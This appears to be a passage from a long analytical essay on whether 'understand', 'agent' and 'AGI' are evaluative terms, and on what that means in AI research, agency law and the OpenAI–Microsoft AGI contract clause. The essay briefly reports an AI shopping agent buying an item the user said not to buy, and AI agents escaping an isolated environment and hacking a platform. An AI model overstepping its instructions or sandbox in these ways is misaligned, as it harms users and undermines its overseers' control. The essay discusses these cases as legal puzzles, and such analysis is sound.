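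Naming a program's loop "UNDERSTAND" can mislead people even if "understand" is not an evaluative word, just as labeling salt as sugar misleads customers though neither word is praise. The prestige of understanding helps explain why misleading names usually overstate what a program does, since hardly anyone would choose an unflattering name. But a modest name such as "next-word predictor" can also mislead, because it describes only the training task.

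### Training and mechanisms

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) gave one of the best-known arguments that language models do not understand language. They defined meaning as the relation between a linguistic form, such as a written sentence, and what someone intends to communicate with it. A system that learns only from text receives the forms but not the intentions, so they concluded that it "has a priori no way to learn meaning", however much text it receives.

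Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them in small talk. Then a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, and the octopus has no idea what to suggest. Today's chatbots can answer such questions easily, but this doesn't refute the argument, which concerns what a system could learn from text rather than how good its answers are.

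Bender and Koller's argument has become less relevant because many models now learn from images as well as text. They may also underestimate how much a model can learn from text alone. People write differently about Lyon and Marseille partly because the cities are in different places, and Beckmann and Queloz cite research that found representations of latitude and longitude inside Llama 2, a model trained on text. Bender and Koller could fairly reply that a map is no use to someone who can't connect it to the places it shows, but a model that represents where cities are has still learned more than which words tend to go together.

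Beckmann and Queloz judge models by their internal mechanisms, and distinguish three kinds of understanding that build on one another.

| Kind | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Connects different descriptions of the same thing | Links "the colored bridge in SF" to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge |
| State-of-the-world | Connects concepts into facts and keeps track of changes | Links Michael Jordan to basketball |
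| Principled | Finds a rule that unifies many facts | Stops relying on memorised sums and finds a general method |

The last kind draws on a phenomenon called grokking, in which a model seems to only memorise its training examples for a long time, then abruptly starts getting new ones right. Its internal organisation typically becomes simpler at the same time, as we would expect if it had replaced memorised answers with a rule.

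The main evidence for conceptual understanding comes from a 2024 study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers found a pattern of activity that they called the Golden Gate Bridge feature. McDermott warned about this sort of name, but the researchers tested whether it fitted. The feature responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to images of it. A feature for bridges in general might do the same, so they checked that this one was most active only when the Golden Gate Bridge was involved. The feature could still have been a by-product with no effect on the model's answers, so they raised its activity to ten times its normal maximum. Claude then answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" when asked about its physical form.

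This is good evidence that the feature affects what the model writes. Beckmann and Queloz add that it must be possible to misapply a concept. They think the feature plausibly meets this condition, because training gave it the function of representing the bridge, so a system that activates it for something else has made an error. But the researchers found the feature with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's overlapping patterns of activity. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge a continuing debate about whether such tools find the features a model actually uses.

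They also accept that models recite memorised passages and rely on shallow word associations. They therefore think it is a mistake to ask whether language models as a class understand. A model might work out one answer from a general rule and copy the next from its training data.

The two sides would accept different evidence of understanding. On Bender and Koller's argument, no test score could show that a system trained only on text had learned meaning, but training that connected words with things or speakers' purposes might show this. Beckmann and Queloz would look for a mechanism that unifies different cases and helps produce the right answers. They should withdraw a claim of understanding for a particular task if the model turned out to be retrieving stored passages, or if changing the relevant feature made no difference to its answers.

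### Understanding in different settings

Stokhof (2025) argues in *On Travelling Concepts* that nobody should expect one set of criteria for understanding. He calls understanding a travelling concept, one that people use in many practices and adapt to each. A teacher who says a pupil understands calculus applies a different standard from a university hiring a mathematics professor. Stokhof holds that in both cases the speaker credits someone with an ability, and that the word serves as a "mark of success".

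Stokhof also argues that understanding involves a norm because it comes in degrees, so we can call it sufficient or insufficient. But coming in degrees isn't enough to show that a norm is involved. "Tall" is one of his own examples of a word that depends on a comparison, as in "tall for a 12 year old", and calling a child tall for her age doesn't evaluate her.

Stokhof cares less than Beckmann and Queloz about what happens inside a system and more about what it can do. Someone who says that Amsterdam is in the Netherlands but can't find either on a map doesn't know where Amsterdam is. Verbal tests work for people because those who answer correctly can usually do such practical things too. Stokhof also expects speakers who understand language to justify what they say and respond to objections. He concludes that a chatbot without a body does not understand language as people do, and that anyone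 who insists on saying it "understands" is "forking the concept". He leaves open whether the same concept would cover both people and machines that could also act in the world.

One of Stokhof's arguments seems wrong. He says that a system trained on random grammatical sentences would be structurally and functionally the same as one trained on real text, and infers that accuracy is irrelevant to the system itself. But as Beckmann and Queloz explain, a model learns to distinguish two things only if doing so helps it predict the next word. Distinguishing the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge would not help a model predict random sentences, so the two systems would differ in the features that matter here.

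This objection does not undermine his more general point that whether people accept machines as participants in human activities depends partly on what those activities are for. Cheetahs run faster than any athlete, but nobody enters them in the Olympics. A hospital might accept a machine's diagnosis and still want a doctor who can be held responsible for it. When people need more precision, they can stipulate what a term means, and Stokhof gives contracts as an example.

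### "Real understanding" and "true scientist"

People often say that a chatbot understands in a sense but doesn't *really* understand. In *Dual character concepts and the normative dimension of conceptual representation*, Knobe, Prasada and Newman (2013) studied a similar pattern in concepts such as scientist, art and love. They proposed that these concepts have two criteria for membership, one based on concrete features and the other on the values those features serve.

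*Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts* describes a physics professor who runs experiments and writes papers, but clings to a theory whatever the evidence shows. People tend to agree that she is a scientist in one sense, but that when you think about what it really means to be a scientist, she isn't one. Knobe and colleagues ran five experiments, and in those on membership, participants gave this double answer about things that had the right features for a category but did not fulfil its value.

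Thick concepts have a single standard for membership, while dual character concepts have two. An act that harms nobody and shows no wish to harm isn't cruel in any sense, but the professor is a scientist by one criterion and not the other.

It sounds natural to say, "There's a sense in which the model understands the poem, but ultimately it doesn't understand it at all." However, Tobia, Newman and Knobe (2017), in *Water is and is not H2O*, found the same pattern for a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical make-up. The two criteria for being water are surface features and deeper causal properties, and neither involves values. Knobe, in *In a Deeper Sense*, describes another kind of case, in which someone has a status but did not acquire it legitimately. Phillips and Plunkett (2023) argue from three studies that general features of language probably explain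 the pattern, without any special class of concepts.

"Real understanding" seems closer to "real water" than to "true scientist". *Jack is a True Scientist* explains the second criterion as a commitment to an idealised function, which for a scientist would plausibly include finding the truth. But a bored pupil can really understand calculus without any such commitment. If he turned out to have memorised the answers, we would decide that he didn't really understand it, because his performance would have a different cause. Beckmann and Queloz look for this kind of difference inside models.

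The adjective "understanding" is an exception, because calling a boss understanding praises her patience and sympathy. A widower who says that a chatbot doesn't really understand his grief may mean that it doesn't care about him, and his complaint is then more like the one about the professor.

Surveys may not settle which comparison is better, especially if they allow only yes-or-no answers. Knobe (2026) points out that most participants may feel drawn to both answers and still have to choose one. An even split on whether chatbots understand could therefore come from people who all agree that chatbots understand in one sense but not in another.

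### How understanding compares with intelligence

"Understand" behaves much like "intelligent" on the cancellation test. A speaker can attribute understanding without approving of it, as in "The model understands how to make nerve gas, and I wish it didn't". But the speaker can't also deny success, since "She understands the proof, but she's wrong about how every step works" is close to a contradiction. Understanding is more closely tied to getting things right than intelligence is, because an intelligent person can still be badly mistaken about a subject.

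The extension test gives a mixed result for "understand". A teacher who thinks calculus is a waste of time can still tell which pupils understand it by setting them unfamiliar problems. But someone with no feel for what matters in a poem might not be able to tell a reader who understands it from one who has only counted its syllables. This is evidence that some uses of the word are slightly evaluative, and that the evaluation depends more on the subject being understood than on whether anyone admires understanding.

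To apply the agreed-facts test, suppose Bender and Koller accepted every result about the Golden Gate Bridge feature. They could still deny that a model trained only on text understands the bridge, because their theory of what understanding requires differs from Beckmann and Queloz's. Using a separate name for each kind of understanding could settle this disagreement, as with skill and learning efficiency. It would not settle Stokhof's question about which activities machines should take part in, and people's values rightly affect the answer to that question.

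"Understand" looks like a success term, with some room for evaluation in choosing the standard for success. Like "intelligence", it shows little sign of including ethical praise in its meaning. But how a system produces its answers matters more to whether it understands than to whether it is intelligent. Chess fans call a champion brilliant whether she wins by calculation or by instinct, but an examiner who discovers that a pupil copied his answers will stop saying that the pupil understands.

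Saying what a program understands also makes the claim easier to check, but it doesn't settle how well the program must understand it. Mitchell quotes IBM's statement that its Watson program "understands context and nuance in seven languages". A buyer could test Watson on jokes and sarcastic remarks in each language, but would first have to agree with IBM on whether to compare it with a tourist or a native speaker.

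## Calling software an agent

Technology companies sell "AI agents", programs that can browse the web, use a customer's accounts and place orders with little supervision. "Agent" is hardly a compliment, so hidden praise is less of a concern than it was with "intelligent". But the word has at least four meanings, and someone who confuses them can end up blaming a program, or paying for something she told it not to buy.

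| Meaning | Example | What the word does |
|---|---|---|
| Something that acts on its surroundings | A robot vacuum cleaner | Describes |
| A being that acts for reasons | Someone reaching for her coffee | Describes |
| A being that people can fairly blame or praise | A sane adult | Describes, but applying it takes a judgement about fairness |
| A person with legal authority to act for another | A lawyer who settles a client's case | Assigns legal status |

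Computer scientists mostly use "agent" in its broadest sense. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) quote in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, defines an agent as anything we can view as sensing its environment and acting on it, which includes even a thermostat. Many philosophers require more. On one common view, agents act because of what they believe and want, as when a woman reaches for a cup because she wants coffee and believes there is some in it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't require this of AI agents, and they point out that a robot can find its way around a room without having humanlike beliefs about it.

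To call someone a moral agent is to say that people can fairly judge her conduct. It isn't praise, since murderers are moral agents too, but deciding whether a nine-year-old is one, for example, requires a view about when blame is fair. *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) summarises a 2025 manuscript by Paul Formosa and colleagues, who found that current AI systems lack genuine moral agency but can simulate limited forms of it.

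Legal agency is different again, because nobody could discover it by examining the agent. Once a client dismisses his lawyer, she can no longer settle his case, although her mind and abilities have not changed.

### DeMott's argument

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) is an influential summary of American agency law. The law professor Deborah DeMott was its sole Reporter, roughly the chief drafter. The *Restatement* defines agency as a relationship between two people, in which the principal shows that she wants the agent to act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent agrees. Because the relationship is fiduciary, the agent must be loyal to the principal and not use the position for his own benefit.

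In *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026), DeMott argues that software doesn't meet these conditions. It is not a legal person, so it can't enter into a relationship based on consent or owe anybody loyalty. Mik's 2026 review, *A Warning on Agentic AI*, quotes DeMott's alternative, which treats such software as "an instrumentality" that a developer makes and a user puts to work, and as the legal agent of neither. On this view, the software's sophistication and the length of time it can work unsupervised make no legal difference.

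Mik adds that agents are liable for losses they cause, and infers that an agent must have assets of its own. That inference goes too far, since a penniless nephew can be his aunt's agent. But the nephew can at least owe his aunt money, which a program can't.

Companies can be agents, so an agent doesn't have to be human. Shruti Rajagopalan, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), notes that for two thousand years nonhuman legal persons, including corporations and Hindu idols, have operated through human officeholders. Courts can question, prosecute and replace these officeholders. An AI system may have no such officeholder, so Rajagopalan thinks making it a legal person would not be enough to hold anyone to account.

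### An order against instructions

Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), by Aashis Luitel, gives the example of a shopper who tells an AI agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent finds one and buys it anyway. The retailer's records show an order from her account, the AI company's show her instruction, and the payment service's show the charge, and all of these records may be accurate.

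Suppose first that she had sent a human assistant. An agent has actual authority only if he reasonably believes the principal wants him to do what he is doing, and this assistant knew she didn't. She might still have to pay because of apparent authority, which protects outsiders who can't see a principal's instructions. If she had led the shop to believe he could buy things for her, and the shop reasonably relied on this, the sale would stand. She could then recover her loss from the assistant. If she had done nothing to mislead the shop, she would owe it nothing, and the shop would have to seek its money from him.

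When software replaces the assistant, the shopper and the shop no longer have an assistant they could sue. Mik argues that if the software is simply the shopper's instrument, the shopper is liable without any need for the doctrine of apparent authority. She would pay the shop and might then claim against the developer for selling a faulty product or breaking its contract with her. *Acting with AI* (2026) likewise leaves cases of pure tool use to the ordinary law on defective products and inadequate warnings.

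*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), discussing Indian law, holds that an order binds whoever deployed the software if the software was an instrument "acting within scope". The shirt was outside the scope of the task, so calling the software an instrument doesn't settle whether the deployer is bound. Scope is also an odd thing to attribute to a tool, since a tool has no authority to exceed. Even people who reject agency law for software seem to need some of its ideas.

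DeMott partly accepts this. She suggests that apparent authority could provide "anchor points for liability" when someone presents a tool to outsiders as able to act for them. In the shirt case, the shopper may have approved the software's access to her account weeks earlier. The retailer receives a valid access token, data that shows this approval, but cannot see the later instruction not to buy.

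Mik objects that apparent authority only makes sense if the outsider believes she is dealing with two parties, and that customers who use a company's chatbot may see only the company. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about refunds on bereavement fares, and the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. A Canadian tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and ordered the airline to pay. Mik's objection fits that case better than the shirt example, because a retailer that receives an order from a shopping agent may know that the customer and the software are separate.

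In practice the shopper will probably pay for an AI agent's mistaken purchase. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, published in November 2026, names American Express as the only card provider that offers protection against such mistakes. The article compares an AI agent to a person you give your credit card to. If that person buys the wrong thing, your bank still considers the purchase authorised. The comparison is fair to the bank, but it omits that someone who lends a friend her card can demand the money back from the friend.

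DeMott warns against this kind of selective borrowing from agency law. Another agency rule could be even worse for the user. The law normally treats a principal as knowing whatever her agent knows that matters to the agent's job. Suppose the shopping software had processed a notice that a heater was dangerous before ordering it for a landlord. If the software were a legal agent, a court could treat the landlord as having known about the danger, although he had never seen the notice. DeMott thinks such a rule could simplify litigation. Mik is more cautious, partly because it is hard to extract what a neural network "knows."

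### The case for using agency law anyway

Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law* explains agency law by its purpose, which is to let people act through others without escaping the consequences by doing so. This purpose applies equally well to someone who delegates her shopping to software. But DeMott can achieve much the same result by making users answer for their tools, so the argument from purpose doesn't show that anyone needs to call the tool an agent.

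A better argument against DeMott concerns laws that depend on intention. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's software agents escaped a badly isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that American hacking laws are poorly suited to such cases, as Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*. The main statute applies to a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer. If the software was only an instrument, and nobody at the company meant it to break in, it is hard to find anyone who committed the offence.

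*The Phantom Agent* (2026) proposes that courts should sometimes treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without treating the system as a person or giving it moral standing. This would close the gap while keeping people responsible. It also answers DeMott's main point about personhood, since it doesn't require software to consent to or own anything.

DeMott's supporters can reasonably reply that legislators could instead make it an offence to run dangerous software carelessly. Courts would then examine what the company did, without having to ask what a program intended. That seems the cleaner solution, but it requires a new law, and until then courts have to decide cases under existing law.

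The instrument view also oversimplifies the human side. Christina Lee, in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that developers keep influencing software that supposedly acts for its user. *AI Agents are not ready* adds to the list of influences the companies that train the model, host it and supply its tools. When the software buys the shirt, any of them might be the cause. Lee takes this as a reason to adapt agency law, although dividing responsibility among several companies would still be difficult whatever the software was called.

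*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), by Deven Desai and Mark Riedl, takes a middle position that avoids most of these problems. They oppose applying agency law directly to software, but suggest that engineers use that law as a list of harms to prevent, such as an agent exceeding its authority. To prevent this, a developer could require a separate confirmation before any purchase.

### Measuring agency by degrees

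Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put aside the legal question and grade AI systems from 0 to 5 on each of four features. Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction. Efficacy is the ability to affect the environment. Goal complexity ranges from pursuing a single simple aim, through breaking a hard task into many subgoals, to forming new goals without limit. Generality is the range of tasks a system can handle. They illustrate the scheme with four older systems.

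| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

They keep the scores separate, which avoids the arguments over averages that the ten-ability definition of AGI faces. A regulator can see that the car needs more physical safeguards than Claude, and that Claude could cause trouble in more areas of life.

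Efficacy is the least neutral of the four. A rater scores it by combining how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters. Limited influence over physical objects scores 3, the same as moderate influence through people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that an environment's importance depends on the things "that humans value the most". The scale therefore rests partly on a value judgement, although a rater using the finished table may not have to make one.

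The table also leaves gaps. AlphaGo scores 1 because the rules of Go limit what it can do, but it dominates its simulated world, and a rater who called that comprehensive control would give it 3. Shopping software is harder to place because it fits none of the table's three kinds of environment. It doesn't work in a simulation, need a person to carry out its decisions, or handle physical objects.

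*Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) uses a rival measure, "agenticness", which also includes autonomy and goal complexity but replaces efficacy and generality with adaptability and the complexity of the environment. It says that ChatGPT on its own is not agentic, whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 middling scores. The two schemes may not disagree about anything the chatbot does, because the first classifies systems as agentic or not, while the second scores them by degree.

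Noam Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), raises the possibility that the case for applying agency law strengthens as software becomes more autonomous. But no amount of autonomy enables software to consent or to owe a debt. A legal agent must also remain under the principal's control. That allows considerable independence, since a client can instruct a lawyer without supervising every letter, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define full autonomy as working with no oversight or control. A system at the top of their scale would therefore be a worse candidate for legal agency than one slightly below it.

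Grades could still affect liability without making anything an agent. Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that the law could sort AI agents as it sorts animals, from Pomeranians to wolves, by how domesticated or dangerous they are. The owner of a wolf has more responsibility than the owner of a lapdog, and that responsibility doesn't depend on the animal agreeing to represent its owner, as a legal agent would.

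### Hidden praise or borrowed consequences

Agents owe their principals loyalty, and bleach is a cleaning agent, but it doesn't follow that bleach owes anyone loyalty. That argument uses "agent" in two different senses, a mistake logicians call equivocation. The mistake is much harder to spot with software that books flights, because the software does some of what a human agent does.

Equivocation can help either side in a dispute. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, has accused companies of using human-like language about AI agents to avoid liability. If someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, he said, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" This is a good answer to a company that blames its own software, but it helps the shopper less, because she told the tool *not* to do something. The credit card comparison works against her because it likens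 the software to a trusted friend when the bank seeks payment.

By the cancellation test, none of the four meanings of "agent" carries much praise. "She is my agent, and I wish she weren't" sounds fine, and so does "He is a moral agent and a monster". The test is more useful for showing what follows from calling something an agent. A lawyer who says "She is my agent, but she owes me no duty of loyalty" contradicts the legal definition, but a programmer can truthfully say the same about software.

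On the extension test, someone indifferent to human concerns could pick out the things that sense and act. He could also identify legal agents by looking for agreement and control, though in borderline cases he would have to judge what it was reasonable to believe. He would do worst with moral agents, because without a sense of when blame is fair, he couldn't say whether a sleepwalker or a nine-year-old is one. So evaluation most plausibly helps determine what "agent" covers when the word means a moral agent.

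The shirt example is almost a ready-made agreed-facts test, since the three companies can accept one another's records and still dispute the bill. They disagree about who should bear the loss, not about what the software did or whether it deserves an honourable title. Values rightly affect the answer, but they would affect it just as much if everyone called the software a program.

A draft bill could turn the confusion into law. The June 2026 discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, from Senator Mark Warner's office, defines a "custodial user agent" as software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with large online platforms for her. The draft places duties on the software itself, which must follow the user's directions, act with the care of "an ordinarily prudent person", and do nothing that benefits the agent at the user's expense. But the software has no money of its own,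 and the company that sells it may well earn a commission on each purchase.

The draft does require that company to take reasonable measures to make its software comply, and holds it answerable for a "pattern or practice" of violations. One unwanted shirt would breach the software's duty, but might not be enough for the company to be fined. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests the better approach of moving the duty of loyalty to someone who can owe it. In Warner's draft, that could mean replacing "agent" with "agent provider" in the list of duties.

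## The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft tried to define AGI in a contract more exactly than ordinary speech does. From 2019 to April 2026, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. The companies reportedly changed the test in 2023 and brought in an outside judge in 2025, before dropping the question and using dates instead.

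| Version | Trigger | Who decided | Evidence that could settle a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board | Comparisons with human workers, if both sides agreed on which work to count |
| 2023 (reported) | Systems able to make about $100 billion in profits for early investors | Apparently still the board | Accounts if the profits had to be real, forecasts if the ability was enough |
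| October 2025 | A declaration of AGI by OpenAI, confirmed by experts | An independent panel | The panel's verdict |
| April 2026 | The end of 2030 for payments and of 2032 for the licence | Nobody | A calendar, plus accounts to check a cap on the payments |

### The board's decision

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft defined it in almost the same words. The contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

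In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) traces the clause to July 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. OpenAI later explained on its website, in a passage quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*, that its board would determine when it had attained AGI and that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms excluded AGI. Ticong (2025), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, says Microsoft could have kept using existing models after OpenAI declared AGI but risked losing access to later ones. The contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI on its own.

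The board had this power for a respectable reason. The clause was meant to prevent commercial exploitation or abuse of very capable AI, as *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent* explains. The board ran a nonprofit whose declared primary duty was "to humanity", so in principle it could put safety ahead of investors.

But the nonprofit that would decide whether OpenAI had achieved AGI also controlled the business that would benefit from declaring it. After a declaration, OpenAI could have withheld its best technology from Microsoft or offered it to someone else, and Microsoft would have lost the source of future improvements to products such as its Copilot assistants. If the nonprofit decided that OpenAI had not achieved AGI, Microsoft would have kept its access and OpenAI would have kept receiving money and computing power. OpenAI could also use the possibility of a declaration in negotiations without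 making one.

Microsoft accepted this in 2019 because hardly anyone expected the question to come up. The Information reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the provision, since people in the industry considered AGI a fantasy. Emails that GeekWire found in court filings fit this account. In early 2018 Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, told colleagues that he had visited OpenAI a year earlier and seen no "immediate breakthrough in AGI".

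If the question had come up, the definition would have left a lot to argue about. Suppose that office work accounts for 45% of jobs and 65% of total pay, and that an AI system outperforms people at all office work and nothing else. The system outperforms people at most work if work is measured by pay, but not if it is measured by the number of jobs.

Whether the system qualifies also depends on the date of the prices. If the system cuts the price of office work by three quarters and employers buy the same amount as before, office work falls from 65% to about 32% of what employers pay, and the system no longer qualifies at the new prices. The parties could have avoided this by fixing a list of jobs, weights and a base year, much as statisticians do when they measure inflation.

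OpenAI has described AGI more loosely elsewhere. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) called it artificial intelligence "with the ability to outperform humans", which taken literally would include a pocket calculator. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* refers to systems that are "generally smarter than humans", with no mention of economic value. Neither phrase would have replaced the contract's definition, but Microsoft's lawyers could have quoted both to show that OpenAI had no settled standard. They might have had the chance, because judges can review some decisions that a contract leaves to one party, such as whether a customer is satisfied.

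### A test worth $100 billion

In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a very different test in 2023. In the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, could claim. That total was about $100 billion, according to documents OpenAI gave to investors.

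There was a maximum because OpenAI then capped what investors could earn, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The cap was high. In a 2019 email quoted by GeekWire, Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, wrote that it was "larger than 90% of public companies".

Court evidence supports the size of the figure. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target of $92 billion on about $13 billion invested. But the documents describe what Microsoft hoped to receive, so the claim that the companies defined AGI by such a sum still depends on The Information's reporting, since they did not disclose the 2023 agreement.

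The target was also due to grow. California Insider describes a memo to Microsoft's board under which the $92 billion would rise with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025. Four increases of 20% would bring it to about $191 billion, even without inflation. If the definition of AGI followed this target, the amount OpenAI had to earn to meet the definition would have risen every year.

Journalists disagree about how the profit test related to the older definition. The Decoder describes it as an extra condition, so a system would have had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work *and* meet the profit threshold. Ticong describes two separate routes, a declaration by the board or a profit threshold. If an ordinary chatbot had made enough profit, it would still not have counted as AGI on The Decoder's account, but on Ticong's, Microsoft would have risked losing access to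 later models.

The word "ability" could have caused even more trouble, because deciding whether a company's systems are able to make $100 billion requires a forecast. Accountants can check whether the company has already made that much, though they may argue about which costs to deduct. The two tests would have been met at least several years apart, since according to The Decoder OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

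This also affects who would have gained from a declaration that OpenAI had reached AGI. If investors had to receive the profits first, Microsoft would have lost its access only after collecting its full return, and would have had much less reason to resist. If a forecast was enough, OpenAI could have cut Microsoft off before paying it. Reports conflict on how much Microsoft stood to lose by then. One of The Information's sources said Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed until 2030, whether or not it was AGI, but The Information has also reported that a board decision could end that access early.

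### The expert panel

By 2025 each company had something the other needed. OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated mission. According to court filings reviewed by GeekWire, Microsoft could block this because its investment gave it approval rights over changes to OpenAI's structure. Landymore writes in *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking* that relations became bad enough that OpenAI reportedly considered an antitrust suit.

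The clause gave OpenAI bargaining power, but Data Center Dynamics, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI had discussed removing it because it could deter investors. Few companies want to pay for data centres to train a system they may later have no right to use. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the founders had not known they would need so much capital, and would otherwise have chosen a different structure.

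Microsoft (2025) announced the compromise in October. OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Some of Microsoft's rights would no longer depend on whether AGI had been reached.

| Term | When it would end |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology | When OpenAI reached AGI |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | When the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first |
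| OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue | When the panel verified AGI |
| Limits on the size of models Microsoft could build with OpenAI's technology in pursuit of AGI | When OpenAI declared AGI |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | At the end of 2032, with or without AGI |

The announcement therefore referred to three different events: reaching AGI, declaring it and having it verified. The contract may have been more precise. If it wasn't, the companies could have disagreed about Microsoft's exclusive rights during the months between a declaration and a verdict.

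The revenue share gave OpenAI a strong reason to want the panel to verify AGI. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* puts the share at roughly 20%. Suppose that OpenAI took in $60 billion a year, and so owed Microsoft $12 billion a year. If the panel had verified AGI in the middle of 2027, OpenAI would have saved $42 billion by the end of 2030. Microsoft's stake of about 27% in OpenAI would have offset about $11 billion of its loss, but Microsoft would still have been much better off if the panel had not verified AGI.

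Transformer notes that nobody outside the companies knew how the panel would work or what definition it would use. When OpenAI announced new investors in February 2026, it said in a joint statement with Microsoft, quoted by Willison, that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been achieved were unchanged. The statement was little help to people who had never seen the definition.

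If the profit test was still in force, it referred to a maximum profit for early investors that no longer existed. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that since the October restructuring every shareholder has owned ordinary stock, which gains value in proportion to the company's success. The companies may have dealt with the missing maximum in the October agreement, by writing the old figure into it or by going back to the charter's definition.

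### How the clause ended

On 27 April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft published the same list of new terms. OpenAI will continue to pay Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI 2026). Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a revenue share (Microsoft 2026).

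Neither announcement mentions AGI. Willison inferred from the words about technology progress that the clause no longer applied, and so did the journalist Mary Jo Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed this in September when he told reporters that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore" (Axios, quoted in Tech Trenches).

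A declaration that AGI has been reached would no longer affect these payments. OpenAI gave up the chance to end them early, and in return got a cap on them and permission to sell all its products through any cloud provider. Foley points out that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon and Google, so the permission partly covered what it was already doing. Microsoft lost its exclusive rights but no longer had to worry that a declaration would end the payments.

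### Was thickness to blame?

Vagueness and a conflict of interest can explain almost all of this trouble without thick concepts. Suppose a landowner receives royalties until a quarry is "exhausted", and the quarry company decides when that is. The word expresses no praise, but it is vague because some stone always remains, and the company saves money by applying it early. The landowner will want an outside surveyor or a fixed end date, just as Microsoft wanted a panel and then accepted dates.

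The timing also suggests that money mattered a great deal. The charter's definition was just as evaluative in 2019 as in 2025, but in 2019 Microsoft's executives hardly cared about it. The clause became a problem when AGI looked possible and the rights that depended on it had become extremely valuable. This shows that thickness wasn't enough on its own to cause the problem, though it may still have contributed, since a thick term might also cause trouble only when real cases come up.

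The conflict of interest can't explain everything either. A finding that OpenAI had achieved AGI would have saved it a lot of money under the October terms, yet OpenAI never publicly declared AGI while the clause was in force. It may have doubted that a panel would agree, or found the threat of a declaration more useful than making one and starting a fight with its biggest backer. Its leaders may also have thought that OpenAI had not achieved AGI.

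On the cancellation test, the contractual term implies no praise. A Microsoft lawyer could say "They have built AGI as the contract defines it, and I wish they hadn't" without sounding odd. The extension test is less clear. Someone who despised commerce could still apply "economically valuable" by looking up what employers pay for each kind of work, even though the phrase sounds evaluative. The same person would find "outperform" harder to apply. If an AI tutor raises exam results but leaves pupils bored with the subject, whether it outperforms a human teacher depends on what good teaching is.

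For the agreed-facts test, suppose both companies had accepted every measurement and still disagreed about whether the system was AGI. To find out why, we could imagine reversing the payments, so that Microsoft gained if the system was declared AGI and OpenAI gained if it wasn't. If the companies would then swap sides, they were disagreeing about money. If each would keep its answer, a better explanation would be that they differed about which work matters or what counts as doing it well.

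The panel could have provided a real version of this test. If experts with no money at stake had read the same evidence and disagreed about the tutor, that would have been good evidence that an evaluation of performance, though not ethical praise, helps determine what the charter's definition covers. The companies dropped the clause before any panel had to decide.

### A number, a panel or a date

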